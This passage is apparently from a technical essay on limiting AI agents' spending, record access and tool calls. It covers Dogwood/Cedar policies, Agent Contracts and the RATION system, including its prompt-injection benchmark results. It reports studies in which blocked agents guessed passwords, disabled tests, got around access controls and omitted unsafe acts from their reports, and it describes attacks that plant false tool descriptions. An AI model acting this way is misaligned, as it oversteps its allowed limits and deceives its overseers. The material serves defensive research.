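Payment limits cover only money. The most developed example for tool calls in general is Dogwood, a policy language that AWS released in August 2026. It extends Cedar, the stateless language that AWS customers already used to write rules for agents. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains how Dogwood adds a second kind of condition, which can refer to the agent's earlier calls. A program separate from Cedar keeps the total, evaluates the condition from a log of events, and passes the result to Cedar as part of the request's context. Cedar still decides whether to allow the call.

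AWS runs Dogwood in its AgentCore gateway. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises customers to treat the language model as an untrusted actor, which rules out letting the model keep its own count.

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a budget rule for a tool that transfers money. The rule forbids a transfer if the amounts requested in the past five minutes, including the current one, add up to 3,000 or more. With transfers of 1,000, the first two go through, and the third fails because it would bring the total to exactly 3,000. To allow spending up to and including 3,000, a company has to write "more than 3,000" instead, which in this example raises the amount the agent can spend from 2,000 to 3,000.

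The gateway logs a request when a policy authorises a call, a response when the tool finishes successfully, and an error when a policy denies the call or the tool fails. A budget rule has to specify which of these events to add up.

According to InfoQ, AWS warns that a session's spending cap can fail if the rule adds up responses instead of requests. Suppose the cap is $5,000 and the agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. If the rule adds up responses, the total is still zero when the gateway checks each transfer, because none of them has finished. All three go through, and the agent spends $6,000. If the rule adds up requests, the totals are $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, and the gateway denies the third transfer.

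AgentCore allows only one authorisation check at a time in each session, according to a tutorial by AWS staff that HKU SPACE AI Hub republished. This doesn't solve the problem, because the gateway can still approve all three transfers, one after another, before the bank finishes the first.

Adding up requests has the opposite fault. If the gateway authorises a $2,000 transfer and the bank's system then returns an error, the logged request still counts toward the limit, even though no money moved. For a hard limit, counting too much is safer than counting too little, but a few failed transfers could leave an agent that is working properly with nothing to spend until the window has passed. A transfer that the gateway itself refuses counts only as an error, so it shouldn't reduce the allowance.

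### What the service can't express

AWS allows at most 25 such policies in each policy engine, three temporal operators in each policy and a 24-hour window in any condition. Because of the 24-hour maximum, a company can't write the monthly limit that a British bank applies to recurring payments. It can't write a limit per calendar day either, because the window always runs back from the current request. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to add windows tied to the clock. Each total also covers just one session, so a new session starts from zero.

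An operator that counts distinct values may be the most useful one for the support desk. Dogwood's standard library includes one, so a rule could limit an agent to five different customers but let it open the same record as often as it needs. AWS's guide to its own service describes only counts and sums. With a plain count limited to five, an agent would reach the limit by opening one customer's record five times.

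A Dogwood rule that adds up requests can use only numbers that appear in the call, such as the value of a transfer. To limit the number of records, it would need a tool with an input for the maximum number of rows, as would a gateway that reads only headers.

Rules that depend on history are also harder to verify. Cedar evaluates each request on its own, so its analysis tools can prove that a set of policies has a given property for every possible request. According to InfoQ, AWS says it built a separate language for policies with temporal conditions because those tools can't analyze them. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) explains why NVIDIA's developers adopted Cedar in a sandbox for agents. Their reasons include the ability to compare policies automatically and a path to temporal policies. Dogwood currently can't give them both for the same set of rules.

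A company that wants to run Dogwood outside AWS also has to build a reliable event log. InfoQ lists trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and strict separation between customers among the requirements. AWS says the interpreter it released in August is for testing the language, not for making real decisions, but it has since introduced a Dogwood Local Engine for governing agents' actions.

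### The private bank's $60,000 cap

The AWS tutorial applies Dogwood to an imaginary private bank, where an agent looks up clients, checks market prices and carries out trades for advisers. The compliance team wants to cap total trades at $60,000 per session, and the tutorial gives the expected results.

| Trade | Value | Session total if it went through | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $15,000 | $15,000 | Allowed |
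| Second | $22,000 | $37,000 | Allowed |
| Third | $30,000 | $67,000 | Denied |

The rule above this table wouldn't reliably produce these results. It permits a trade if the "cost" fields in the past 24 hours of requests to the tool that looks up market prices add up to less than $60,000. That total doesn't include any trades, whether requested or completed.

The rule could match the table if every price request contained the value of the upcoming trade. But nothing in the tutorial ensures this, and a tool that looks up share prices has no obvious need for that value. An agent could look up one price with a cost of $1 and then place ten trades of $20,000 each. It would have traded $200,000, but the rule's total would be $1. Another agent could use up its allowance by looking up prices without ever trading.

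The second fault is in how the tutorial's rules combine. In Cedar and Dogwood, a request goes through if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. The tutorial writes the $60,000 cap as a permit, alongside separate permits for trades that follow a recent price check, trades that follow a client lookup, and trades that are below $25,000 or have an adviser's approval. If a bank installed all of these as printed, a trade that broke the cap would still go through whenever one of the other permits applied. The $30,000 trade in the table would need only a price check in the previous 30 seconds.

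Both faults are easy to fix. The bank can add up the cost of the trade requests themselves, including the current one, and write the rule as a "forbid":

$$\text{forbid the trade if} \quad \sum_{\text{trade requests in the past 24 hours}} \text{cost} > \$60{,}000.$$

AWS's documentation on writing policies uses this pattern for its 3,000 budget. With the corrected rule, the gateway would deny the $30,000 trade but allow one of $20,000, because that would bring the total to $57,000. The rule should count authorised trades, not just completed ones, for the same reason as with the three simultaneous transfers.

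A bank could have found these problems by testing. AWS offers a mode that logs what a policy would decide without enforcing it, and a test with one price check followed by several trades would have shown the cap failing. Few people would find the problems by reading the rule, because it mentions $60,000, a sum and a 24-hour window, and the table below it is correct.

### Costs that appear only afterwards

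A trade request includes the trade's value, so a gateway can check it in advance, but the cost of an agent's own computation usually isn't known until the agent has incurred it. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) reports a case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. That is about $4,300 a day, so if spending was steady, a $1,000 budget would have stopped them in under six hours.

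Ye and Tan propose putting such budgets in a contract along with the task. A contract has seven parts, which they write as

$$C = (I, O, S, R, T, \Phi, \Psi).$$

$I$ and $O$ describe the input and the required output, and $S$ lists the tools and skills the agent may use. $R$ is a set of budgets, for example 100,000 text tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5 in external costs. $T$ sets how long the contract lasts, $\Phi$ defines success, and $\Psi$ defines when the work must stop. An ordinary permission covers roughly $S$. Under a contract, the agent loses its authority to continue as soon as it exhausts any one budget in $R$.

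A program outside the agent measures consumption after each action and halts the agent when it passes a limit. The number of text tokens a model uses becomes available only when a call ends, so this can't prevent one expensive call from breaking the budget. If the budget is $B$ and a single call can use at most $c_{\max}$, the most an agent working one call at a time can consume is just under

$$B + c_{\max}.$$

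In one of Ye and Tan's tests, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the program halted it. An overrun of 40% hardly matters when it costs a few cents. A company that wants a strict limit can cap the length of each reply and reserve that many tokens before the call, as with the holds on database queries.

An agent can also split its contract among helpers, whose combined budgets must not exceed its own. Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10% to 15% in reserve and returning whatever a helper doesn't use to a shared pool, so that misjudging a helper's needs matters less. They report no violations of the limit on combined budgets in 50 trials with three agents. But that limit applies to the budgets when the software hands them out, so checking it takes only simple addition. The agent that used 56,000 tokens was in the same set of trials, so budgets that add up correctly don't guarantee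 that total consumption stays within the limit.

Their largest experiment had agents write and revise code for 70 programming problems, once with a contract and once without.

| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of revision allowed | 6 | 3 |
| Token budget | None | 50,000 |
| Average tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The token budget probably accounts for little of the 90% saving directly, since the average run with a contract used only 7% of its budget. Agents with a contract also had half as many rounds and received regular messages about how much they had left, and the experiment doesn't separate the three effects. Without a contract, token use varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 73,000, so a few runaway attempts, which a budget is good for stopping, must have raised the average a great deal.

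The agents with contracts solved 37 of the 70 problems instead of 42. Ye and Tan note that this difference isn't statistically significant ($p = 0.13$), but a test this small could easily miss a real loss of a few percentage points. A company would have to decide whether a tenfold saving justifies solving perhaps one fewer problem in every 14.

Cloud companies are starting to offer computing budgets as a standard feature. In December 2026, AWS previewed dollar limits on what customers spend on models through its Bedrock service, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). Limits like these protect the agent's principal from a large bill, but they don't restrict how many customer records the agent reads, since reading 100,000 records with one query may cost almost nothing.

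### Google's rules for agents in Gmail

On 24 November 2026, Google announced new controls on how agents reach Gmail, Drive, Calendar and its other office software. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) describes Google-run servers through which agents can call ready-made tools. The servers come with user confirmations, audit logs and settings for administrators. Smith (2026) explains in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* that, from 1 February 2027, Google's terms will require any tool driven by an AI agent to use these servers.

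The restrictions built into these servers apply to the kinds of action an agent can take. When Smith checked the list of Gmail tools two days after the announcement, an agent could search and read mail, write drafts, apply labels and move messages to the trash. Sending, replying and forwarding were available only to partners that Google had approved. In Drive, an agent could read and create files but couldn't share or delete them.

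Removing an agent's right to send messages stops an unauthorised mailing campaign completely, which no limit on the number of messages does as well, but it also blocks the single reply a user might want. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports complaints from business customers and developers that Google's controls could make it harder to build agents. A permission to send ten messages a day would have been a compromise between no sending and unlimited sending.

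The list also still lets agents move messages to the trash, which is the most relevant gap. The rules about kinds of action therefore wouldn't have protected Summer Yue's inbox. A limit of 20 deletions an hour would have protected all but the first 20 messages.

Google limits amounts in a different way. Its *Usage limits* sets quotas for the Docs server in requests per minute, for a developer's whole project and for each of its users. The quotas help manage capacity, but when Google introduced the new system in May 2026, it said the system would also protect against "unintended large-scale data egress", meaning large amounts of data leaving by mistake. Google expected fewer than 1% of active developers to need more than the standard allowance.

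Developers who need higher quotas will be able to pay for them. This makes sense for a limit on load, because the payment covers the cost of the extra work, but much less sense for a limit on authority, because the person whose mail the agent reads doesn't decide whether to raise it. Agents that keep using Google's older interfaces after February will get only the standard quotas, even if the developer has paid for more, so Google is also using quotas to push developers toward the new servers.

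A user who connects an agent to Gmail therefore approves a permission that specifies the kinds of action fairly precisely, but Google and the developer agree on the quota separately. Limiting an agent to 20 deletions an hour or 50 messages per task would require the quota to be part of what the user approves and to count messages instead of requests.

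## Setting limits from the request and from past tasks

Someone still has to choose limits such as 20 deletions or 50 messages. A user who wants one email sent can say so, but few users know how many records or tool calls a task will take. If a company sets one limit for every task, it has to be high enough for the largest, which makes it loose for the others. RATION, a system that Du and colleagues published in October 2026, instead sets limits using the wording of the request and records of similar tasks. It develops an older idea about military secrets, that an organisation should decide how much risk it can bear and let people use up that amount.

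### A budget for risk

In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, examined how the Pentagon controls classified information. The rules were so rigid that some users avoided them. For example, the military treated video from Predator drones in Iraq as unclassified and protected it with improvised practices. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), JASON proposed first deciding how much loss the country could tolerate, such as a certain number of secret documents a year. This limit had to be above zero because every operation carries some risk. Officials would then share information until the risk reached the limit, instead of keeping the risk as low as possible.

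JASON's plan measured risk in tokens. One token might represent the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on a screen for one day, and each access would use up some of the reader's tokens. *Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2007) summarises the plan in three stages: measure the risk of each kind of access, cap the risk for any single document, and finally cap the total risk for the whole organisation.

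At IBM, Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, gave risk a formula:

$$\text{risk} = \text{probability of damage} \times \text{value of damage}.$$

If a leak would cost $10,000 and an access has a 1% chance of causing it, the risk is $100. The system allows any access whose risk is below a "soft boundary" and refuses any above a "hard boundary". Between the two, it allows the access but deducts the risk above the soft boundary from the user's line of risk credit. With a soft boundary of $50 and a credit of $1,000, a user could make 20 accesses with a risk of $100 each.

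The sum of these credit lines limits only the risk that the system deducts, although Cheng and colleagues write that the organisation's total risk always stays below it. If reading one customer record carries a risk of $1, the support agent could read all 100,000 records without using any credit, even though the expected damage would be $100,000. JASON's version doesn't have this gap because every access uses tokens.

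### Why few organisations tried it

The most obvious difficulty was that the probabilities were guesses, as Cheng and colleagues admit. They answer that every access rule is a guess about how people will behave. Molloy and colleagues add that a fixed supply of tokens limits the damage even if the estimates are inaccurate. A fixed supply limits the number of tokens, but if the true risk is ten times the estimate, the expected damage can be ten times what the organisation meant to accept.

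Nobody had worked out who should get the tokens either. Molloy and colleagues proposed an internal market in which employees would buy and sell them, and expected many readers to think it naive to trust a market with security. Administrators would also no longer have a fixed answer to whether a particular person may open a particular document, because it would depend on how many tokens that person had left.

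*Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, which describes a similar design for the US military, lists further obstacles. The software would need current information about people, computers and their surroundings, and many officials would consider it illegal to show secrets to someone without a clearance. The developers didn't expect the design to be in full use before 2016.

Du and colleagues suggest a simpler reason: ordinary permissions worked reasonably well while only people used them. Nobody seems to have asked the organisations that kept ordinary permissions why they did, so all these explanations are informed guesses.

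### How RATION chooses its numbers

RATION mostly avoids having to estimate harm by counting things that software can measure exactly. It keeps a separate count for each rather than combining them into one risk score. This makes the counts reliable, but a permanent deletion and a new calendar entry each add one to the same total.

Du and colleagues use the example request "Email the report to alice@example.org, using at most two messages." Before the agent starts, a component called the Provisioner calls a language model twice, first to pick the category of task that fits best, here "report delivery", and then to extract the limits the user stated and attach each one to a tool. The mail tool may then send only to Alice, and at most twice. A stated limit can restrict the values a tool accepts, the amount in one call (such as $200 per transfer) or the total over the task. The model is instructed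 not to add limits that the user didn't state.

RATION uses earlier tasks in the same category to set the limits that the user left out. It lists every tool the agent used in those tasks and sets thresholds on three quantities: the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact an outside party ("write or execute" calls), and the number of text tokens.

By default each threshold is the 95th percentile of the past values. If there are $n$ past runs, RATION sorts them from lowest to highest and takes the value in position

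$$\lceil 0.95\,n \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 past runs this is the 95th value, so at most five runs went higher. With fewer than 20 runs, the formula always picks the highest value on record.

While the agent works, a monitor that doesn't use a language model checks each call before it reaches the tool. It blocks any call that breaks a stated limit or uses a tool outside the list. If a call would exceed a learned threshold, the monitor holds it and prompts the agent to reread the request and consider whether the call is necessary. It then raises that threshold by half.

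A threshold of 20 calls therefore becomes 30 after the first interruption and 45 after the second. After $k$ interruptions it is

$$20 \times 1.5^{k}.$$

An agent that insists on continuing every time would be interrupted only 22 times before reaching 100,000 calls. The learned threshold is therefore a soft limit with no hard cap, and the agent decides whether to continue, even though an attacker may already have misled it.

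RATION has two weaknesses for a company that wants to protect records. A bulk query counts as one call, and any records it returned would raise the token count only after the agent had read them. If the model twice fails to produce a valid list of stated limits, RATION runs the task without any.

### Results against prompt injection

Du and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Perplexity, tested RATION on four collections of simulated tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. An attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted. The researchers learned the thresholds from four-fifths of the user requests at a time and tested them on the rest.

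| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, RATION | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap, GPT-5.4 | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| ASB, GPT-4.1 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |

RATION was compared with 13 other defences that work outside the model. On each of the four benchmarks, none of them had both fewer successful attacks and more completed tasks under attack than RATION. Tool Filter, which fixes a short list of tools before the agent reads anything, let only 11.2% of attacks succeed on DTap. But its agents finished 27.3% of their tasks under attack, compared with 69.1% for RATION and 65.7% with no defence.

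The near-perfect results on AgentDyn and AgentDojo should carry somewhat less weight because they come from GPT-4.1, an old model that is easily compromised by these attacks. Without a defence, 0.0% of the attacks on AgentDyn and 0.2% on AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-5.4. Du and colleagues chose the weaker model because a defence can't show an improvement when nearly every attack already fails. DTap is therefore the better guide to what RATION adds to a more capable model.

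DTap covers 14 areas of work, and the benefit varied between them. In customer service, the attack success rate fell from 40.6% to 4.0%. In medicine it fell only from 48.5% to 39.4%, perhaps because an attacker there can succeed by changing a diagnosis, which doesn't require extra calls.

Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker knows the defence. In DTap's telecom area, ordinary attacks succeeded 6.4% of the time against RATION. When Du and colleagues let an automated attacker study RATION's design and refine each attack over up to 200 attempts, the rate rose to 15.7%. All of this attacker's successful attacks worked by altering a tool's description. In one case, the attacker added a false billing rule, and the agent looked up a bill of $75.89 but told the customer it was $80.00.

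RATION assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. When the researchers restored the descriptions from a clean copy before each run, the rate fell to 1.2%, even though the attacker could adapt again. No limit on quantity would have caught the false bill, because the agent made the same single call that an honest answer required.

### Which limits did the work

Du and colleagues also switched on RATION's controls one at a time, so their results show how much the limits on quantity contributed.

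| Controls in use | Successful attacks, DTap telecom | Successful attacks, AgentDyn | Tasks completed under attack, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Stated limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| Plus stated totals | 14.7% | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| Plus list of allowed tools | 6.4% | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Plus learned thresholds | 6.4% | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Most of the improvement came from rules that a stateless check could enforce, such as "send only to Alice" or "use only these tools". The stated limits on single actions and the list of tools together account for 33.4 of the 35.9 percentage points gained on DTap telecom and 34.5 of the 52.3 gained on AgentDyn. Some of these rules contain a number, such as a maximum per transfer, but none requires a running total.

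Stated totals helped a little on DTap telecom and a lot on AgentDyn, where they cut successful attacks by more than half without reducing the number of completed tasks. The learned thresholds made no difference to attacks on DTap telecom. On AgentDyn they stopped about three-quarters of the remaining attacks, but the agent completed fewer tasks under attack. It also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 63.3% instead of 70.0%, but that difference is only four tasks out of 60 and could be chance.

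The learned thresholds probably work better than these tests suggest, because RATION added them last, when they could catch only what the other three controls had missed. They would catch more at a company whose users rarely state any limits. The benchmarks also mostly reward an attacker for getting the agent to do one wrong thing, such as sending one email to the wrong person, which a limit on quantity is unlikely to stop. A better test would involve an attacker who wants all 100,000 customer records, but nobody has run one yet. RATION also reduced unsafe behaviour after ordinary web errors, where no attacker was involved.

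The choice of percentile made almost no difference on AgentDyn. With the 80th percentile, 1.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.4% for the 95th and 1.0% for the highest past value. But AgentDyn has only 20 ordinary requests in each of its three areas, and RATION learned from 16 of them at a time, divided among several categories. If each request supplied one past run, every category had fewer than 20 runs, so the 95th percentile and the highest value were the same. The gap between 1.4% and 1.0% would then be due to chance, and the experiment provides little evidence about which percentile a company with thousands of past tasks should choose.

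### Rare tasks that need a lot

A threshold set at the 95th percentile of past tasks will interrupt up to one in 20 similar tasks. At a support desk with 300 tickets a day, each threshold would cause up to 15 interruptions a day. That is tolerable if an interruption only makes the agent reread its instructions, but if the company turned a threshold into a hard limit, up to 15 customers a day might not get an answer.

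Moving to the 99th percentile would cut this to three a day, but a percentile ranks past tasks and doesn't measure how far apart they are. Suppose that of 100 past tickets, 97 needed between one and three records and three, which merged the accounts of large corporate customers, needed 200 each. A limit at the 95th percentile would be 3 records and would block every merger, while a limit at the 99th would let an attacker read 200 records on an ordinary ticket.

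The better solution is to give mergers their own category and threshold. In RATION's tests, attacks succeeded slightly less often with separate categories than with one set of limits for a whole area of work (6.4% versus 7.5% on DTap telecom, and 1.4% versus 2.1% on AgentDyn). Du and colleagues checked 100 of the category choices by hand and found them all reasonable.

But choosing the category then becomes a security decision that depends on who wrote the request. RATION treats the user's request as trusted. At a support desk, the text that describes the task is often a customer's email, and an attacker can send an email that says "please merge our 200 accounts". The company would have to choose the category from something the customer doesn't control, such as whether the account belongs to a corporate customer. Stated limits should also come from the company's instructions, not from the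 ticket.

### Histories that already contain excess

Past runs show what an agent did, which may be much more than the task required. Suppose that on one ticket in ten, the support agent can't find a customer's name, so it opens every account in the customer's street and reads 50 records. The 95th percentile is then 50 records per ticket, although no ticket needed more than three. RATION would learn this behaviour as normal.

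Du and colleagues took their histories from runs without attacks, so at least no attacker had inflated them. A company's own logs may include attacks. If an agent handles 300 tickets a day, an attacker who made it read 50 records on just 16 of them would raise that day's 95th percentile to 50, because those tickets would fill positions 285 to 300 when ranked by records read.

Thresholds can also rise without an attacker. If a company recalculates them every month and includes the runs in which the agent passed its old threshold, those runs can push the new threshold higher. A threshold of 20 that rose by half every month would reach about 228 after six months. To prevent this, the company could leave out the runs that triggered an interruption until a person has checked whether they needed the extra calls. It could also have someone check how many records a sample of tickets required.

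### Attacks that stay below the threshold

A patient attacker can exploit the gap between what a task needs and what the threshold allows. If tickets need two records on average and the threshold is five, an agent under an attacker's control can read three extra records per ticket without being interrupted. At 300 tickets a day, that is 900 extra records a day, enough to copy the whole database in about 111 days. An attacker could keep this up by hiding instructions in a help article that the agent consults on every ticket.

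RATION can't detect this pattern because its counts reset with each task. The support desk's separate daily limit would help, and the company could set that from its history too. If the agent normally opens about 600 records a day and has never opened more than 700, a limit of 800 would reduce the attacker's share to about 200 a day. If tickets are mostly independent, daily totals vary proportionally less than single tickets do, so the limit can be closer to normal use.

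### Tasks without a history

RATION puts a request that fits no known category into a fallback category, where the agent may use every available tool and each threshold is the highest that any other category has. It is therefore most permissive with unfamiliar tasks. This keeps unusual work from failing, but for anything it can't undo, a cautious company would start with a low limit that a person can raise.

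A new agent has no past tasks to learn limits from, so Du and colleagues had GPT-5.4 invent plausible requests, ran the agent on them and learned the limits from those runs. Attack success changed by less than one percentage point on all four benchmarks, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 63.3% to 53.3% on AgentDyn and from 80.0% to 48.3% on ASB. The most likely explanation is that the invented tasks didn't use some of the tools that real ones needed, so RATION left those tools off its list.

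A company could run RATION's monitor for its first weeks without letting it block anything, and replace the invented runs with real ones as they accumulate. During that time the agent would need fixed limits that someone chose by hand, because it has no history and nobody has seen its mistakes yet.

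## What happens when an agent reaches a limit

A company that sets a limit also has to decide what the software does when the agent reaches it. The agent may have a good reason to continue, because the task is unusually large, or it may be confused or under an attacker's control. The software usually can't tell which, so the company has to consider both cases.

| Response | Cost if the agent was right | What it saves if the agent was wrong |
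|---|---|---|
| Block the action | The task waits until someone raises the limit | Everything beyond the limit, unless the agent finds another route |
| Slow the agent down | The task takes longer | Whatever someone notices and stops in time |
| Ask the agent to reconsider | A few seconds of computing | Everything beyond the limit, but only if the agent changes its mind |
| Ask a person | The person's time, and a wait | Everything beyond the limit, but only if the person refuses |
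| End the session | The task waits, and the agent may lose track of its work | Everything beyond the limit, including attempts by other routes |

Suppose the agent reaches the support desk's limit of five records on 100 tickets, and has a good reason to open more on 95 of them. If blocking it causes a delay that costs $5 on each of those 95, the total is $475, so blocking pays off only if it prevents more than $95 of damage on each of the other five. Suppose asking an employee costs $1 per ticket, or $100 in all, and the employee catches three of the five bad requests. Asking then pays off once the damage exceeds about $33 per bad request. Above about $188, blocking is better, because the two requests the employee misses do more than $375 of damage, which is the amount asking saves compared with blocking.

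Slowing an agent down helps only if someone is watching and can interrupt it. If Summer Yue's mail tool had allowed only one deletion a minute, OpenClaw would have deleted just a few messages before she reached her computer. Yan similarly suggests a short countdown before reversible actions, during which the user can cancel.

### A job stopped halfway

A half-finished job can be worse than one the agent never started. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records from an old system to a new one, and a limit blocks it after 600. Employees now have to look for customers in two places, and the next billing run may miss some customers or bill them twice. The limit blocks both the 400 changes needed to finish the job and the 600 needed to undo it.

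The simplest precaution is to count the records first. A read-only query would show that the job involves 1,000 records, and the software could request a higher limit before the agent moves any of them. The company would have to answer one question, but it would have nothing to repair if the agent turned out to be wrong.

Sometimes the agent discovers the size of a job only as it works. It then needs to keep some of its allowance for going back. If undoing one change takes $u$ actions, an agent with a limit of $L$ can still undo all of its $k$ changes only if

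$$k + uk \le L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k \le \frac{L}{1+u}.$$

If the limit is 600 actions and undoing each change takes one action, the agent should stop and ask after changing 300 records, while it still has enough actions left to undo them all. This halves what it can do without help. A company could instead give the agent a separate allowance for undoing changes, restricted to those the software has recorded the agent making. Without that restriction, an attacker could use the allowance to delete other records.

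Another option is to divide the job into batches, such as all the customers of one branch office, that each leave the data in a usable state. But some jobs can't be undone. If the agent has emailed a price change to 600 of 1,000 customers, it may be fairest to email the other 400, and a person has to decide whether to do so.

That person needs to know which 600 customers the agent has dealt with. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents report such things. They gave coding agents a tool for handing a blocked task to a person, then had a language model rate 3,149 of the resulting reports. Of these, 99.7% fully described the obstacle, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress. It would be safer for the tool that moves the records to keep the list of customers.

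### How agents react to being stopped

Blocking one action leaves the agent free to try others, and agents often do. Chen and colleagues gave eight models software repairs to make and introduced faults that only outside help could fix, such as source files the agent had no permission to change. On average, the agents had seen enough to recognise the problem by about the eighth step but made another 39 tool calls, and 34.0% of runs continued to the 80-step limit. In 3.9% of runs, the agent tried something unsafe, such as guessing a password or disabling a test, always after it had enough evidence to stop.

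Giving agents a tool for handing tasks over to a person, with instructions to use it, cut the share of runs that used up all their steps to 6.7% and the share with unsafe attempts to 0.7%. It also made some agents give up too soon. In ten runs, the agent handed over a task because of a temporary fault that would have cleared on a retry.

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) studied how agents react to ordinary errors with no attacker involved. In 2,000 runs, they simulated problems such as missing files, missing web pages and websites that refused requests because the agent had exceeded a rate limit. The agents did something unsafe in 64.9% of these runs, such as searching places unrelated to the task, getting around access controls or contacting strangers for help. They left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports. In 406 successful runs without errors,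 the same method found only one comparable behaviour, so the errors seem to have triggered the unsafe behaviour.

Du and colleagues repeated two of these tests with GPT-5.4, on 12 tasks with a missing page and 18 with a rate-limit error.

| Runs with unsafe behaviour | Missing page | Rate-limit error |
|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | 69.5% of 840 | 91.7% of 180 |
| Du and colleagues, no defence | 83.3% of 12 | 11.1% of 18 |
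| Du and colleagues, RATION | 0% of 12 | 0% of 18 |

The two studies differ on which error is worse. One likely reason is that Jha and colleagues counted unsafe actions that an agent planned or attempted, while Du and colleagues counted only those that succeeded. An agent that tries to get around a rate limit and fails appears in the first row but not in the second. The gap may also have other causes, because Jha and colleagues tested several models and agent systems, while Du and colleagues tested one combination.

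With RATION, the count for missing pages fell from ten of 12 runs to none, which is too large a change to be chance. The drop from two runs to none for rate-limit errors could easily be chance. Du and colleagues credit RATION's running totals, which interrupt an agent whose search grows much longer than usual. But RATION's other controls, including its list of allowed tools, were also on, so the experiment doesn't show how much the totals contributed.

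Of these tests, the rate-limit error is the most similar to a company's own limit. It suggests that an agent refused by one tool will often look for another way to get the same data, so a limit has to cover every way of getting it. However, the refusals came from a website and didn't state a rule set by the agent's principal. Agents may respond better to a clear rule. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave three models written policies about when to act and when to ask, and their accuracy was between 97.3% and 100%.

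A refusal should therefore state the rule and give the agent an acceptable way to stop, such as reporting what it has finished. The surrounding software must also let the agent stop. In a small test by Jha and colleagues, one agent initially gave up on a blocked website, but a setting that told it to persist until it reached its goal made it resume, and it got around the block. The researchers recorded 52 unsafe behaviours in 40 runs with this setting and 39 in 40 runs without it.

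### Ending the session

An agent can't look for another route once the software has shut it down. Jha and colleagues calculated what would have happened if every run had ended after a fixed number of steps.

| Run ends after | Unsafe runs prevented | Successful ordinary runs cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 69.8% | 49.8% |
| 5 steps | 50.1% | 35.5% |
| 10 steps | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| 20 steps | 5.3% | 4.4% |

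None of these settings looks attractive. A limit that prevents half of the unsafe runs also cuts off more than a third of the successful ones, partly because the calculation uses one limit for every task and agent system, although some need many more steps than others. Unsafe runs tended to be longer than safe ones relative to the task's normal length, so a separate limit for each kind of task would probably work better. Ending the session makes most sense after the agent has tried to get around a refusal, because an honest agent with a large task has little reason to do that. The company also has to carry the old total into any new session.

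### Asking the agent to reconsider

RATION's learned thresholds work this way, leaving the agent to decide whether to continue. This causes little disruption when the agent was right, and it may help a confused agent that has drifted from its task.

An attacker can tell the agent in advance how to answer at a checkpoint. Du and colleagues tested this by planting text that told the agent to answer yes at any checkpoint and repeat the call. The attack succeeded in 0.6% of cases against RATION, compared with 9.0% without a defence. But RATION's hard limits may have blocked most of these attempts, so the result doesn't show that agents make good decisions when asked to reconsider.

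Agents are also unreliable at deciding when to ask a person. Pochampally gave ten models the same 48 situations in two forms, first as a proposed action to judge and then as a task to carry out with tools. Every model asked the user less often when carrying out the task. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two forms differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but the result supports having the software ask automatically when a count reaches a set number.

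### Whether asking a person works

Yan's experiment shows how well people answer such questions. Its 113 participants, who had no professional software background, each supervised a simulated agent through the same day of 18 actions. The task required 11 of these, and the agent overstepped in the other seven. One group approved or refused every action. Another saw only the actions that a language model referred to them. The third set rules in advance for four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

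| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts about overreaching actions that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Standing rules produced fewer prompts than asking people to approve each action, but they blocked a smaller share of overreaching actions, by 20.1 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under standing rules.

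Participants sometimes approved actions they had earlier ruled out. In 56 cases, a participant had said that the agent should never take a particular action, but then chose "ask" for that kind of action. When prompted, participants approved 24 of the 56.

Yan's results don't show approval fatigue, a common explanation for poor answers in which people approve without much thought after many prompts. The group with the most prompts refused the largest share of overreach. But the study took about 11 minutes, and fatigue might take days to build up. The results also don't show that standing rules make people careless. Participants who chose "never" for a kind of action saw no prompts for it, so those who did see prompts may have been more permissive to begin with.

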